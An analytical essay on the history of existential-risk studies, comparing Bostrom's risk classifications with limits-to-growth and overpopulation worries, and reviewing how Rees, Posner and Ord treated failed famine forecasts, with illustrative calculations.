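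Bostrom sided with Malthus against Simon about the very long run. Nobody can travel faster than light, so a civilisation that spreads in all directions gains resources at most in proportion to the cube of the time, while its population can grow exponentially. If a civilisation has been expanding at close to the speed of light for 1,000 years, its territory will grow eightfold over the next 1,000. A population growing at 1 percent a year would grow about 21,000-fold in that time. To avoid outgrowing the territory, it would have to grow by no more than about 0.2 percent a year on average. Since settling the galaxy only postpones the limits, Bostrom concluded that the only lasting solution is to restrict the number of new people.

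### Technological arrest

Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers lost potential as well as extinction. If humanity's potential includes a posthuman civilisation, then never developing the technology to reach one is itself a disaster, which he calls "technological arrest". He concludes that we should not blame technology for the risks it brings, since without it our chances of avoiding existential disaster would be "nil".

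That conclusion follows from the definition, as he says himself, and is no guide to how long a society without advanced technology would last. Such a society might survive for hundreds of thousands of years, as our species has so far, and it could not build a doomsday virus. Someone who cares only about extinction would have to compare the risk with and without advanced technology, and Bostrom's "nil" does not help with that comparison.

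Bostrom distinguished "technological arrest" in the strict sense, where the engineering proves too hard, from a stoppage that people choose. In a separate entry he imagined a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that takes over the world, keeps power through surveillance or mind control, and permanently holds humanity below the posthuman level. Meadows and colleagues had found that World3 stopped crashing only when people deliberately levelled off population and capital. Their steady state need not be an arrest, because they wanted to limit people and factories and expected science and the arts to flourish. Bostrom would have to call it an existential disaster if it lasted forever and also froze invention. He also thought that all disasters of this kind were much less likely than sudden extinction, and that they should not play "a dominant role" in our thinking.

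### Astronomical waste

The other half of the joining came a year later, when Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, calculated what humanity loses by waiting. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, and assumed that it has 10¹³ stars, that computers powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷. The supercluster could then support

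10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

minds at once. If each life lasts a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster costs 10³⁸ lives, or about 3 × 10²⁸ a second, which he rounds to 10²⁹. For readers who doubt that a computer could be a person, he also assumes ten billion biological humans around each star, and this still gives more than ten trillion lives a second.

So far this is the extropian case for speed, and it is stronger than any that Simon or More made. A utilitarian who brought settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity. But Bostrom then argues that reducing existential risk matters more than speed. The galaxies will last for billions of years, so a delay of decades wastes a tiny fraction of what they offer, while extinction wastes all of it. He says that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten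 million years.

He does not show the working, but it is short. Let *P* be the chance that humanity reaches the great future, *T* the number of years that future would last, and *d* the years of delay. The expected value is then proportional to *P*(*T* − *d*). If waiting raises the chance by an amount Δ, it breaks even when (*P* + Δ)(*T* − *d*) = *PT*, which gives

*d* = *T*Δ / (*P* + Δ)

With *T* at one billion years, *P* at 75 percent and Δ at one percentage point, *d* is about 13 million years. The number of people per year appears on both sides and cancels out. Bostrom's 10³⁸ minds make the stakes look enormous but don't affect the choice between speed and safety, which would be the same for ten billion people living on Earth for a billion years. The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that later writers mostly use the phrase for the loss from extinction, which suggests they did not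 see delay as the main point.

Bostrom also considers people with a person-affecting view, who hold that those who never exist lose nothing. For them a distant galactic civilisation matters only if people now living might reach it. He thinks it rash to put that chance below 1 percent, since technology might stop ageing within their lifetimes. Someone with this view has to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that everyone now alive dies of old age first. Bostrom gives no figures for this balance, but we can calculate them with the same formula. About 150,000 people died each day in the early 2000s, or 55 million a year out of six billion. At that rate it would take about 110 years for everyone to die, so *T* is now 110 years.

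| Cut in the risk of extinction | Delay worth accepting if all future lives count | Delay worth accepting if only people alive in 2003 count |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 118 million years | 13 years |
| 1 percentage point | 13 million years | 17 months |
| 0.01 of a percentage point | 133,000 years | 5 days |
| 1 in a million | 1,300 years | 77 minutes |

The last column assumes that the technology would end death from every cause, including ageing, and leaves out the value of ordinary lives in the meantime, so it makes delay look as bad as possible. Even so, two people who agree on every fact but disagree about whose lives count could differ by a factor of about nine million on how long to wait.

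The formula leaves out the dangers humanity already faces while it waits, which often matter more than either quantity it compares. If the yearly risk of extinction from existing weapons were 0.1 percent and the delayed technology would have removed it, ten years of delay would lower the chance of survival by about one percentage point. That loss is a million times as large as losing ten years out of a billion. Bostrom's argument therefore favours safety over speed but doesn't establish whether slowing down is safe.

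### Changing the order of inventions

To deal with that problem, Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In biology, for instance, governments would speed up work on vaccines, antibacterial drugs and sensors and hold back anything that helps to make weapons. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had argued in *Wired* in 2000 that people should give up research on some dangerous technologies altogether. Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban is good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because a little cheating does little harm, but a single breach could be fatal with a machine that copies itself in the wild.

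A made-up example shows how this differs from limiting growth. Suppose a dangerous technology arrives 20 years before the defence against it, and each year in between carries a 1 percent chance of disaster. The total risk is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. If researchers delay the dangerous technology by ten years and develop the defence five years early, the gap falls to five years and the risk to about 5 percent. If society slows all invention to half speed, the gap doubles to 40 years and the risk rises to about 33 percent. People might use the extra years to prepare, which would lower the yearly risk. But slowing all technologies equally does not by itself make the defence arrive first.

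Meadows and colleagues could not have used World3 to ask this question, because the model treats industrial capital as one quantity and the danger comes from its size. Simon's reply to them was also about the total, since he expected ingenuity to keep ahead of demand. Bostrom accepts that total output can grow, but worries about what is produced and in what order.

The policy's weakness is that someone must know beforehand which inventions will protect and which will destroy. Much of the biology that produces vaccines also helps people who want to make weapons. Bostrom wanted superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, because a superintelligent machine could help design defences against nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make such a machine safe. In the same paper, he listed badly programmed superintelligence among the possible causes of extinction, but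 thought we would have to face that danger at some point anyway. His argument for early arrival works only if waiting would not give people time to make the machine safer, which he does not show in the paper.

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) complain that the field seems committed to technological determinism, the belief that inventions arrive whatever people decide. Governments have held back some technologies, such as human reproductive cloning, although few companies stood to earn much from that one. Bostrom made a narrower claim about technologies with large commercial potential and bans that must never fail. He also clearly believed that people could change when technologies arrive.

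### The techno-utopian approach and its critics

Cremer and Kemp call the field's founding outlook the "techno-utopian approach". They say it has three pillars: transhumanism, total utilitarianism, and a strong version of longtermism in which effects on the far future often determine what we ought to do now. Their best example, which is much like the case that divides Bostrom from Jonas, is a billion years of sustainable and equitable life without major technological progress. Bostrom's definition puts that future in the same class as a nuclear war that kills everyone.

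By Bostrom's own numbers, a future confined to Earth would be almost as bad as extinction, although calling both disasters does not imply this. His highest estimate is 10⁵² future lives, and an Earth-bound humanity would have 10¹⁶, or one part in 10³⁶. Few people would accept this conclusion, and it conflicts with Schuster and Woods's point that we do not owe future people perfection.

Cremer and Kemp also argue that too few people hold these views to justify building a study of humanity's fate on them. They cite a survey in which 23.6 percent of philosophers identified as consequentialists, a wider group than utilitarians, and a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, of whom 90 percent were men, with a median age in the early thirties. They admit that unpopularity does not make a view false, but they worry about power, since philanthropists have given the field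 hundreds of millions of dollars and its scholars advise governments. They propose that researchers study how catastrophes happen separately from what makes extinction or a particular future good or bad. That would help, though researchers would still need some values to decide which outcomes to call catastrophes.

Other critics look to history. *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* (2021), by the political theorist Apolline Taillandier, traces how transhumanism changed. "Boundless expansion" was the first of More's principles. Harper goes further back in *Elites Against Extinction* (2021), a review in the Los Angeles Review of Books of Thomas Moynihan's history of the idea of human extinction. He objects that the word "eugenics" never appears in the book's 424 pages. He shows that in the 1920s and 1930s a number of British scientists feared for civilisation or the species and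 offered controlled breeding as the cure. The biologist Julian Huxley warned in 1936 that without eugenics humanity would gradually destroy itself, and he later wrote an essay called "Transhumanism". After Hiroshima, Huxley told about 18,000 people at Madison Square Garden that a few hundred atomic bombs might melt the polar ice and give the world a more pleasant climate.

Harper does not accuse today's researchers of malice, and he calls the charge that Bostrom's philosophy contains the ingredients of genocide "rather hyperbolic". Bostrom's 2002 paper does show a trace of the old fear. He lists "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less intelligent people have more children, among the ways humanity might lose its potential, but adds that measured IQ had been rising and that such evolution is too slow to matter. The Extropy Institute condemned racism and racial eugenics. Harper's history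 is good evidence that fear of extinction has served ugly politics and could do so again, but it is not evidence about whether engineered viruses are dangerous.

A defender of the field can also correctly say that the case for preventing extinction does not require any of the three pillars. On the narrowest view that Bostrom considers, extinction matters only because it shortens lives already under way, and nobody alive will see the great future. Even then, six billion people would lose an average of 40 years each, or 240 billion years of life. One percent of that is 2.4 billion years, roughly what the world then lost in four years to deaths among children under five. Bostrom says that on this view reducing the risk is very important but does not outrank everything else. Cremer and Kemp agree that other moral theories give reasons to worry about extinction, such as obligations between generations.

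The defence covers only half of Bostrom's definition, though. Someone can want to prevent extinction without any theory of what humanity ought to become, but they need such a theory to say that a surviving humanity has lost its potential. Counting technological arrest as an existential risk therefore depends on transhumanism or something similar, unlike counting viruses and bombs.

### Andreessen's list of enemies

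In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which separates the optimism and fear that Bostrom had combined. Andreessen claims that a campaign has demoralised society for six decades, or since about the time of *Silent Spring*, by turning it against technology. He says it has operated under names including "existential risk", "sustainability", the "Precautionary Principle" and "the Limits of Growth". His list of "patron saints" includes Julian Simon and David Friedman, whose books were among the ten More recommended, and William Nordhaus, who attacked the methods of world modelling in 1973. Andreessen thinks the planet could easily hold 50 billion people.

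Andreessen has kept the extropians' expectation of abundance and rejected Bostrom's concern about extinction. He is right that the people he groups together all ask others to hold back for fear of a worldwide disaster. But his list includes both advocates of less growth and people who mostly want much more of it and disagree with him about a few technologies.

The manifesto also contains a serious argument, that slowing AI at all will cause deaths that AI could have prevented. Bostrom made this case for speed in 2003 for people who consider only those now alive, but no one can act on it without numbers. About 60 million people now die each year, out of 8.3 billion. Even if AI would otherwise have ended all death at once, 0.7 percent of the people now alive would die during a year's delay, and the delay would be worth accepting if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.7 of a percentage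 point. Andreessen dismisses that risk without estimating it, so he has nothing to weigh against the deaths from delay.

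## Where Bostrom's 2002 classification put overpopulation, depletion and ecological collapse

*Existential Risks*, the founding paper of existential-risk studies, keeps existential risk far apart from the limits to growth, although Andreessen put both on one list of enemies. In the paper, Bostrom sorted humanity's dangers by how many people they threaten and whether anyone could recover. Most of the fears of the 1970s ended up low on his lists, and overpopulation is missing from them. Researchers still use his category of existential risk. For example, ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 review takes its definition of the term from a 2013 paper in which Bostrom refined it.

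### The grid

Bostrom begins with two questions about any danger. Its scope is the size of the group at risk, which can be personal, local or global. Its intensity is how badly each member of the group would suffer, and it is either endurable or terminal. People can recover from an endurable harm or find ways to cope with it. A terminal harm kills them, or cripples them for good so that they can no longer live the kind of life they want. He gives an example for each combination:

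| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom leaves a third dimension, probability, off the chart. The chart's only environmental example is the ozone layer, which he places among endurable global risks. In the text he adds moderate global warming and threats to biodiversity to the same box, along with world recessions and a worldwide dark age that eventually ends. He also counts a world war with conventional weapons and a decade of Nazi-style rule as endurable, but says an endurable risk can still be very serious and unacceptable.

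Permanence therefore matters more in this scheme than the number of deaths. If the famine the Ehrlichs predicted for the 1970s had happened, hundreds of millions of people would have starved, and it would have been classed with the thinning of the ozone layer. World population grew by about 740 million in that decade, so an extra 350 million deaths would have roughly halved the growth. Bostrom made a similar comparison in 2013 with a graph of world population on which the two world wars, the Holocaust and the Spanish flu barely show. In 2002 he had called the worst disasters of the past, including droughts and plagues, "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", a phrase Beard and Torres echo in the title of their history.

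### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom divides existential risks into four categories, whose names come partly from T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men". In a bang, intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate. In a crunch, human life continues but humanity permanently loses the chance to become posthuman. A shriek is a posthuman future that contains only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable, such as a world remade to suit one uploaded human mind. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises and then slowly and irrevocably loses nearly everything we value. Three of the four definitions mention posthumanity, so they are of little use to anyone who does not care whether humanity becomes posthuman.

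Bostrom lists eleven bangs in rough order of probability, and says the ranking is meant mainly to give others something to discuss. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology is first and nuclear war second, followed by the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we may be living, badly programmed superintelligence, an engineered virus, and an accident with self-copying machines. A catch-all for unforeseen dangers is seventh. The last four are physics disasters (such as strangelets), natural disease, asteroids and runaway global warming, in that order.

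Bostrom gives none of the eleven its own probability. He describes a direct method, estimating each disaster separately and subtracting the total from one, but does not carry it out. He also argues indirectly that the absence of any sign of alien civilisations may mean that technological species tend to destroy themselves, and that our own survival so far is weak evidence of safety. From this he concludes that putting the total risk below 25 percent would be misguided and that the best estimate may be considerably higher. He calls this a subjective opinion and gives no time period for it, but says that even a 1 percent risk would deserve serious attention.

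### Warming, species and pollution

Bostrom classes moderate warming as endurable and only runaway warming as existential. In the runaway case, heat releases more greenhouse gas, which causes more heat, until the Earth perhaps resembles Venus, at about 450 °C. He hopes that "we will have technological means of counteracting such a trend" before it becomes truly dangerous. He has no entry for warming of five or six degrees, which would be far worse than moderate warming but nothing like Venus. Climate scientists now think human emissions have virtually no chance of causing a Venus-like runaway, so he was about right to rank it last. But Luke Kemp notes in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* that a 1988 conference in Toronto ranked climate risks much higher, as "second only to a global nuclear war".

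Bostrom leaves biodiversity loss and the buildup of air pollution off his list of bangs because they seem too unlikely to cause a terminal disaster. He excludes supernovae, supervolcanoes and religious doomsdays in the same sentence, and gives no separate reasons. In *Extinction* (1981), the Ehrlichs had compared species to the rivets in an aeroplane's wing. A few can pop out without effect, but sooner or later the wing fails. The comparison is a fair warning, but it gives no estimate of how many species can be lost safely.

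### Depletion as an obstacle to recovery

Resource depletion heads the list of crunches, but for a reason that Meadows and colleagues hardly considered. In World3, dwindling resources bring industry down. Bostrom agrees that the resources a high-tech civilisation needs "are being used up", then supposes that some other disaster has destroyed our technology. The survivors might find too little easily reached coal, oil and ore to climb back to where we are. The risk is a product:

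*P*(permanent collapse) = *P*(collapse) × *P*(no recovery | collapse)

Depletion affects only the last factor, the chance of never recovering. As an invented example, if a collapse has a 5 percent chance of happening and depletion doubles the chance of never recovering, from 10 to 20 percent, depletion adds half a percentage point to the total risk. It can therefore matter in Bostrom's scheme even if shortages never cause a crisis by themselves.

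His argument is stronger for fuels than for metals. Most of the iron and copper ever mined is still on the surface, in buildings, cables and machines, and survivors could reuse it. Coal and oil are gone once burned. Bostrom also notes that recovery would be easier if enough knowledge survived.

### Overpopulation, and its return among machines

The blurb of *The Population Bomb* calls overpopulation "the dominant problem in all our personal, national, and international planning". Bostrom's classification has no entry for it, and he does not explain why, although he had called crowding a very real problem a few years earlier. The omission fits his definition, because a large population does not by itself kill everyone or permanently close off humanity's future. It could do so only by causing something else, such as war or the exhaustion of resources, and those have entries.

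Population growth returns in the appendix, though, where Bostrom explains the most likely whimper. Uploaded minds and machine intelligences could copy themselves almost instantly if they had the resources. Some would spend part of their resources on play, art or whatever else we value, which he calls hobbies. Others would spend everything on growth and copying, and would come to own an ever larger share of resources. Unless someone enforced property rights almost perfectly, the hobbyists might die out, and the universe could fill with busy activity that nobody enjoys. The only way he sees to prevent this is a single highest authority, perhaps a democratic world government, that could tax the others to support the hobbyists.

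In the field's founding paper, Bostrom makes a Malthusian argument about overpopulation by machines in the distant future and calls the danger "a weighty concern" for long-term strategy. He takes it more seriously than overpopulation by humans in the present century.

### Environmentalists and heredity

The second crunch on the list is a permanent world government, perhaps run by an ecological movement, that keeps humanity from reaching the posthuman level. Bostrom gives Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as the best-known such scenario. Jonas had used the same novel to show what we value in ordinary human life. Bostrom objects to such a regime because it would stop people from going beyond that life.

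The third crunch is "dysgenic" pressures. Bostrom writes that an advanced society may depend on having enough intellectually talented people, who in some places seemed to have fewer children. If that went on for long enough, humans might evolve into a more fertile and less intelligent species. He gives three reasons to discount the danger: IQ scores have risen, though he admits this may not reflect real gains; evolution is slow; and genetic engineering would soon let parents choose genes linked to talent or health.

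The worry belongs to an older branch of population alarm, which was about who had children as well as how many they had. In 1937 the psychologist Raymond Cattell predicted that average intelligence in Britain would fall by about three points a generation because less intelligent parents had larger families. When he tested Leicester's ten-year-olds again in 1949, their average had risen slightly. IQ scores have since fallen in a few countries, but in 2018 Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg compared brothers in Norwegian conscription records and found the same fall within families. Since brothers have the same parents, this suggests that schooling or other surroundings caused the fall. Paul Ehrlich did not share the older worry, at least in its racial form, and in 1977 he co-wrote *The Race Bomb* against claims that some races are born less intelligent.

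Bostrom concludes that "the probability of a crunch seems much smaller than that of a bang". He adds that researchers would have to look at crunches more closely if technological and economic development slowed substantially.

### Leslie's longer list

John Leslie's *The End of the World* had given the environment much more room six years earlier. Bostrom calls it an excellent book and sends readers to its first two chapters for more on some of the bangs, so he knew what he was leaving out. The first of those chapters is titled "War, Pollution, Disease". *Apocalypse sooner or later*, a 1996 review in Times Higher Education by the Stanford engineer Ronald Bracewell, sets out Leslie's inventory, which has 27 entries. The seven dangers that Leslie considered well recognised include the destruction of the ozone layer, the greenhouse effect and poisoning by pollution. Bostrom's four categories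 have 23 entries in total, and only runaway warming and depletion are environmental harms.

Leslie also considered how the harms might combine. In *The end is nigh* (1996), an article about the book, he lists warming, ozone loss, industrial poisons, the destruction of rainforests, reefs and wetlands, and farming's reliance on a few species, and says that together they "might culminate in environmental collapse". He also says that the Earth's population was doubling every 35 years, but that figure was out of date. Doubling in 35 years requires growth of 2 percent a year, about the rate of the late 1960s. Bracewell's figure for 1996 is 1.4 percent, at which the population would double in 50 years. It has grown by about 45 percent in the thirty years since.

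Even Leslie has no heading for overpopulation. He treats it as a pressure behind other dangers, and the summary of *Risking human extinction* (1999) mentions "an environmental crisis caused by overpopulation". His list does include the opposite problem, an unwillingness to rear children, and Bostrom considers and dismisses a gradual loss of human fertility. Bracewell thought this was the wrong emphasis, and that the risk "to focus on and proclaim" was whether people could curb population rationally. He expected starvation and civil war to increasingly limit population growth, and some societies to fall back almost to the Stone Age. Growth has slowed since then mostly because people have fewer children.

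Leslie gave environmental dangers more room on his list, but he first put the risk of extinction within five centuries, from all dangers together, at about 5 percent. He raised it to 40 percent because of the doomsday argument, which relies on our place in the order of human births rather than on any particular hazard. Bostrom thought it a mistake to apply that argument to our actual case, and without it Leslie's estimate is far below Bostrom's 25 percent. The comparison is rough, since Bostrom's figure covers lost potential as well as extinction and has no deadline. But Bostrom was clearly more worried than Leslie about the future as a whole, mostly because of new technology, and less worried about the environment.

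In *'Doom soon' scenarios* (2002), Leslie also judged environmental collapse a less likely cause of human extinction than germ warfare. He described a pollution crisis with exhausted farmland, dead seas and soaring temperatures, and added that a collapsing environment could tempt nations into war. *The risk that humans will soon be extinct* (2010) still lists both environmental collapse and germ warfare as possible causes.

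### The scheme of 2013

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom replaced the four 2002 categories with new ones based on technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching maturity. In permanent stagnation, it survives but never reaches maturity, because civilisation collapses without recovering, levels off too early, or repeatedly collapses and recovers. In flawed realisation, humanity reaches maturity in a way that irreversibly wastes most of its value. In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them, which Bostrom thinks we need not worry about in practice.

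The earlier scheme had no place for a species that died out over many centuries through pollution or falling births, because a bang had to be fairly sudden and human life continued in a crunch. The category of human extinction includes such gradual declines. But Bostrom also made it harder to count a collapse as existential. He expects people would eventually rebuild even after a nuclear war that destroyed civilisation, so anyone who predicts permanent collapse must explain why people would not recover. A footnote gives possible reasons, including the loss of a critical resource and an irreversible decline in the human gene pool.

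He also redrew the grid, adding longer time spans and a column for harms that people would barely notice. The environmental examples in that column are warming of 0.01 °C and the loss of one species of beetle. He chose them as examples of trivial harm, and nothing suggests that he expected warming or extinctions to be no worse than this, but the chart includes no more serious case of either.

| Worry | List of 1996 | Categories of 2002 | Scheme of 2013 |
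|---|---|---|---|
| Overpopulation | No heading; a pressure behind other dangers | No entry | No entry |
| Resource depletion | No heading | First crunch, as an obstacle to recovery | A possible reason for permanent stagnation |
| Pollution | Well-recognised risk | Air pollution left off the bangs as too unlikely | No entry |
| Thinning ozone layer | Well-recognised risk | Global, endurable | Global, endurable |
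| Loss of species | Part of environmental collapse | Endurable; left off the bangs as too unlikely | One beetle species: imperceptible |
| Global warming | Well-recognised risk | Moderate: endurable; runaway: last bang | 0.01 °C: imperceptible |
| Ecological collapse | Several harms combined | Shares the first crunch with depletion | Flawed realisation, in one example |

The example in the last row is a small, miserable population that lives in a wrecked ecosystem and has advanced technology but does not use it. The ecological damage would be a symptom of some other problem, since these people would have the means to repair it.

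Bostrom also takes up sustainability, a word that environmentalists had made popular since the 1970s. He compares humanity to a rocket in flight, which can't stay where it is for long, as it could on the launch pad or in space. If it hovers to save fuel, it lasts a little longer and then crashes, so it does better to burn fuel faster until it escapes the Earth's gravity. Bostrom concludes that humanity should look for a sustainable path rather than a sustainable state, which is an alternative to the steady state that Meadows and colleagues recommended. But the comparison assumes that the rocket has enough fuel to reach space, which *The Limits to Growth* disputes.

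### Does the ranking follow from the definition?

A definition can settle which harms count as existential, but not how much the others matter. If an endurable famine has a 10 percent chance of killing 800 million people, and some new technology has a 0.1 percent chance of killing all 8.3 billion, the expected deaths are 80 million from the famine and 8.3 million from the technology. One can put the technology first only by counting future generations, and Sagan's figure of 500 trillion future lives is easily enough to do so. Bostrom openly counts them, and he worries that money for the field might go to global catastrophes with little existential risk. Someone who doesn't count future generations has no reason to rank dangers by permanence alone.

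Biodiversity loss counts as endurable, even though extinct species are gone forever, because people could cope with it and the grid measures only what happens to humanity and its successors. In 2013 Bostrom allowed that biodiversity might be valuable for its own sake, and said that if we are unsure of this we have some reason to protect it, but he did not move biodiversity loss on the chart.

Bostrom also applies his standard of evidence unevenly in the 2002 paper. He writes that for nuclear war to be an existential risk, "it suffices that we can't be sure that it wouldn't" exterminate humankind. He keeps the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in on the list because nobody had refuted the argument for it. A worldwide ecological collapse would qualify by either test, since nobody could be sure that humanity would survive it. Bostrom could answer that his lists rank risks by probability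 and that he found this one too improbable to include. That would be a legitimate judgement, but he gives no reasons for it, whereas he gives several for doubting that physics experiments are dangerous. Cremer and Kemp criticise the field's dominant approach for "arbitrary categorisations of risk". Their criticism seems too strong for Bostrom's grid, which follows from values he states, but fair for some of his exclusions.

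Assessing the dangers one at a time creates a bigger problem, because it misses their combined effect. Suppose that farming could lose 30 percent of its harvest before famine began, and that warming, soil loss, vanishing pollinators and polluted water would each cut the harvest by 10 percent. A careful analyst could rule out each of the four, because none would cause a famine alone. Together they would leave 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, of the harvest, and people would starve. Leslie's environmental collapse allows for such combinations, but Bostrom's list of exclusions does not. The example doesn't show that humanity would go extinct, since a famine on that scale would still be endurable unless something prevented recovery.

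Listing only final causes can mislead in a similar way. Take Leslie's suggestion that a ruined environment could lead to war, and suppose that a severe ecological crisis has a 20 percent chance of occurring this century, that it would raise the chance of all-out nuclear war from 5 to 15 percent, and that one such war in five would end humanity's prospects. The crisis then adds

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.004

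or 0.4 of a percentage point, to existential risk. That is 4,000 times the one-in-a-million chance per century that Matheny used for asteroids. In Bostrom's lists asteroids have an entry, and the whole 0.4 points would appear under nuclear war. A government that used such a list to decide what to study might never look at the environment. Kuhlemann (2019), in *Sexy vs Unsexy catastrophic risks*, says that people tend to neglect or play down slow, complex problems, or see them "re-characterised as something else". Depletion fares like that in the 2002 paper, where it matters only once some other disaster has struck.

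Slowness is a more reasonable ground for a low ranking, and it is probably the real one. Bostrom expected technology to settle humanity's fate, for good or ill, before most slow processes had run their course. If there is a 1 percent chance of this happening each year, a decline that takes 500 years to become irreversible has less than a 1 percent chance of getting that far. If the yearly chance is 0.1 percent, the decline has about a 60 percent chance. On Bostrom's view of technology, this argument answers worries about heredity fairly well. It does not justify a low ranking for a crisis that takes 50 years, such as the standard run of *The Limits to Growth*, which would have about a 60 percent chance of arriving even if the yearly chance were 1 percent. To rank that crisis low, Bostrom needed his other premise, that people would recover.

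## How Rees, Posner and Ord dealt with the failed famine forecasts

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom ranked environmental dangers low without discussing the forecasts that had made them famous. Martin Rees, Richard Posner and Toby Ord did discuss those forecasts. Each wanted the public to take new warnings seriously, so each had a reason to explain what had gone wrong with the old ones. Rees and Posner wrote two of the field's first books. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, published *The Precipice* in 2020, and it is probably now the field's best-known introduction.

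### Admitting the mistake

In a late 2014 lecture printed in the New Statesman, Rees said that the predictions of catastrophe by the Club of Rome and Ehrlich had proved "wide of the mark". He thought the memory of them made people sceptical of the worst climate projections. But he added that "the hazards may merely have been postponed", because there are now more people and they consume more. In *The World in 2050 and Beyond*, Rees (2017) suggested that the failed forecasts were also one reason people had stopped discussing population growth.

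The word "postponed" is a weak point, because anyone can apply it to any failed forecast, and it means little unless the speaker also says what would show that the danger had passed. Rees is also unfair to the Club of Rome. In *On the Future* (2018, new edition 2021) he lists its pronouncements beside *The Population Bomb* as forecasts of mass starvation that proved wrong, but the deadline in *The Limits to Growth* is 2072.

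He does correct one error of the 1970s in that book, the idea that the Earth has a fixed carrying capacity. He thinks the planet could not support anywhere near its present population if everyone lived like better-off Americans, but could support twenty billion people who ate a vegan diet, travelled little and lived in small flats. A forecast that leaves out how people live is therefore incomplete.

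In *Public Intellectuals*, Posner (2001) examined the reasoning behind the forecasts more closely. He collected predictions that Ehrlich had made in popular magazines in 1970, including food rationing in America by the end of the decade and a possible end to all sea fishing within "a decade or two". He traced the errors to "naïve extrapolation", which means assuming that a trend will continue without a theory of what causes it. A bad trend often reverses itself because rising costs push people to look for remedies. Posner did not object to conditional forecasts of where a trend would lead if it continued. He was also fairer to Ehrlich than many critics were, noting that Ehrlich had admitted in 1996 to underestimating the Green Revolution and that Posner himself had been unable to verify some of the wilder quotations in circulation.

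Posner thought that someone should track how forecasters' predictions turn out, and that people should distrust a forecaster who does no better than a random guesser. In the same book, which he wrote before the attacks of 11 September 2001, he described "an era in which we feel safe". A reviewer in The American Prospect (2002) cited this as an example of the poor foresight Posner was complaining about.

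Three years later Posner published *Catastrophe*, about asteroids, strangelets, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism. He treats doomsayers as one cause of public neglect of these risks. Stone (2005), in *Anti-Prognostication*, quotes his remark that "after enough false prophecies of doom, people stop paying attention". Stone's example, from the same page of *Catastrophe*, is Carl Sagan, who said on television in 1991 that burning oil wells in the Gulf War could cause harvests to fail as they had in 1816, but the smoke never rose high enough to do that.

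In 2001 Posner cited Ronald Bailey of *Reason* magazine against Ehrlich. In 2005 the magazine criticized Posner himself in a report on one of his talks, titled *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?* and subtitled "The high cost of the falling sky".

### Ord on famine and depletion

Ord gives the failure much more space and quotes Ehrlich at his most extreme, predicting that within fifteen years there would be "an utter breakdown of the capacity of the planet to support humanity". Such a breakdown would be worse than the mass starvation predicted in *The Population Bomb* and, if permanent, would count as an existential catastrophe. Ord calls the predictions thoroughly mistaken. He reports that famine killed less than a quarter as many people in the 1970s as in the 1960s, though the 1960s include the end of China's Great Leap famine, which exaggerates the improvement. His figure for food per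 person, which had risen by 24 percent since 1968, is better evidence. He gives much of the credit to the Green Revolution and says that Norman Borlaug may have saved more lives than anyone else in history.

Better harvests are only part of Ord's explanation. He accepts that the accelerating growth of world population, which reached about 2.2 percent a year in the early 1960s, was a good reason for concern. The rate then halved because women had fewer children, about 5 each in 1950 and 2.5 when Ord was writing, and not because hunger killed people, as a Malthusian would expect. In his account, the Ehrlichs were wrong about both how much food farmers could grow and how many children people would go on having.

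Ord then asks whether running out of a resource could still end humanity's prospects. He considers fossil fuels, fresh water, metals, topsoil and phosphorus. Running out of fossil fuels might cause a severe recession, but civilisation can run on other energy sources, and people already plan to switch to them. He guesses that failing to find new fossil fuel deposits would, if anything, lower existential risk. For metals, he relies on the failure of earlier predictions and on markets, which slow consumption and encourage recycling and substitution when stocks run low.

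Ord says that there are 26 million litres of accessible fresh water for each person, though badly distributed, and that desalination costs about $1 per 1,000 litres. Rees says that a kilogram of wheat takes 1,500 litres to grow. If all of that were desalinated, the water would cost $1.50, several times the usual price of wheat. A person living on wheat alone needs about 250 kilograms a year, so the water would cost about $370 a year per person, or about $3 trillion for everyone alive, which is around 3 percent of the world's income. Rain supplies most of the water that crops use, so the real cost would be far smaller. Even the full amount would not end civilisation, but hundreds of millions of people could not pay their share and might starve in a world that Ord would correctly describe as safe from existential catastrophe.

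Ord argues that a resource could pose an existential threat only if it were scarce, had no workable alternative, were hard to recycle, and ran down in a way that market forces could not control. He doubts that any resource meets all four conditions but wants researchers to check.

Phosphorus comes closest, since no crop grows without it. The US Geological Survey counts about 74 billion tons of phosphate rock in reserve and yearly production of about 240 million tons, enough for about 300 years at a constant rate. If use grew by 2 percent a year, phosphate would last about 98 years by the formula that gave 95 for chromium. But the reserve figure roughly quadrupled around 2010, when geologists raised their estimate for Morocco, and farmers could recover a good deal of phosphorus from manure and sewage. Topsoil is also hard to replace. In 2020 Daniel Evans and colleagues estimated that 16 percent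 of the conventionally farmed soils they studied would erode away within a century, a grave loss that would still leave most of the land.

Ord thinks rebuilding after a collapse has become easier, because survivors could re-forge iron from old railings and reach coal through abandoned mines. He does not share Bostrom's worry that depletion would stop them, and he notes that people have built civilisation independently at least seven times. His reasoning about salvage is convincing for iron but less so for coal, because deep mines flood once the pumps stop.

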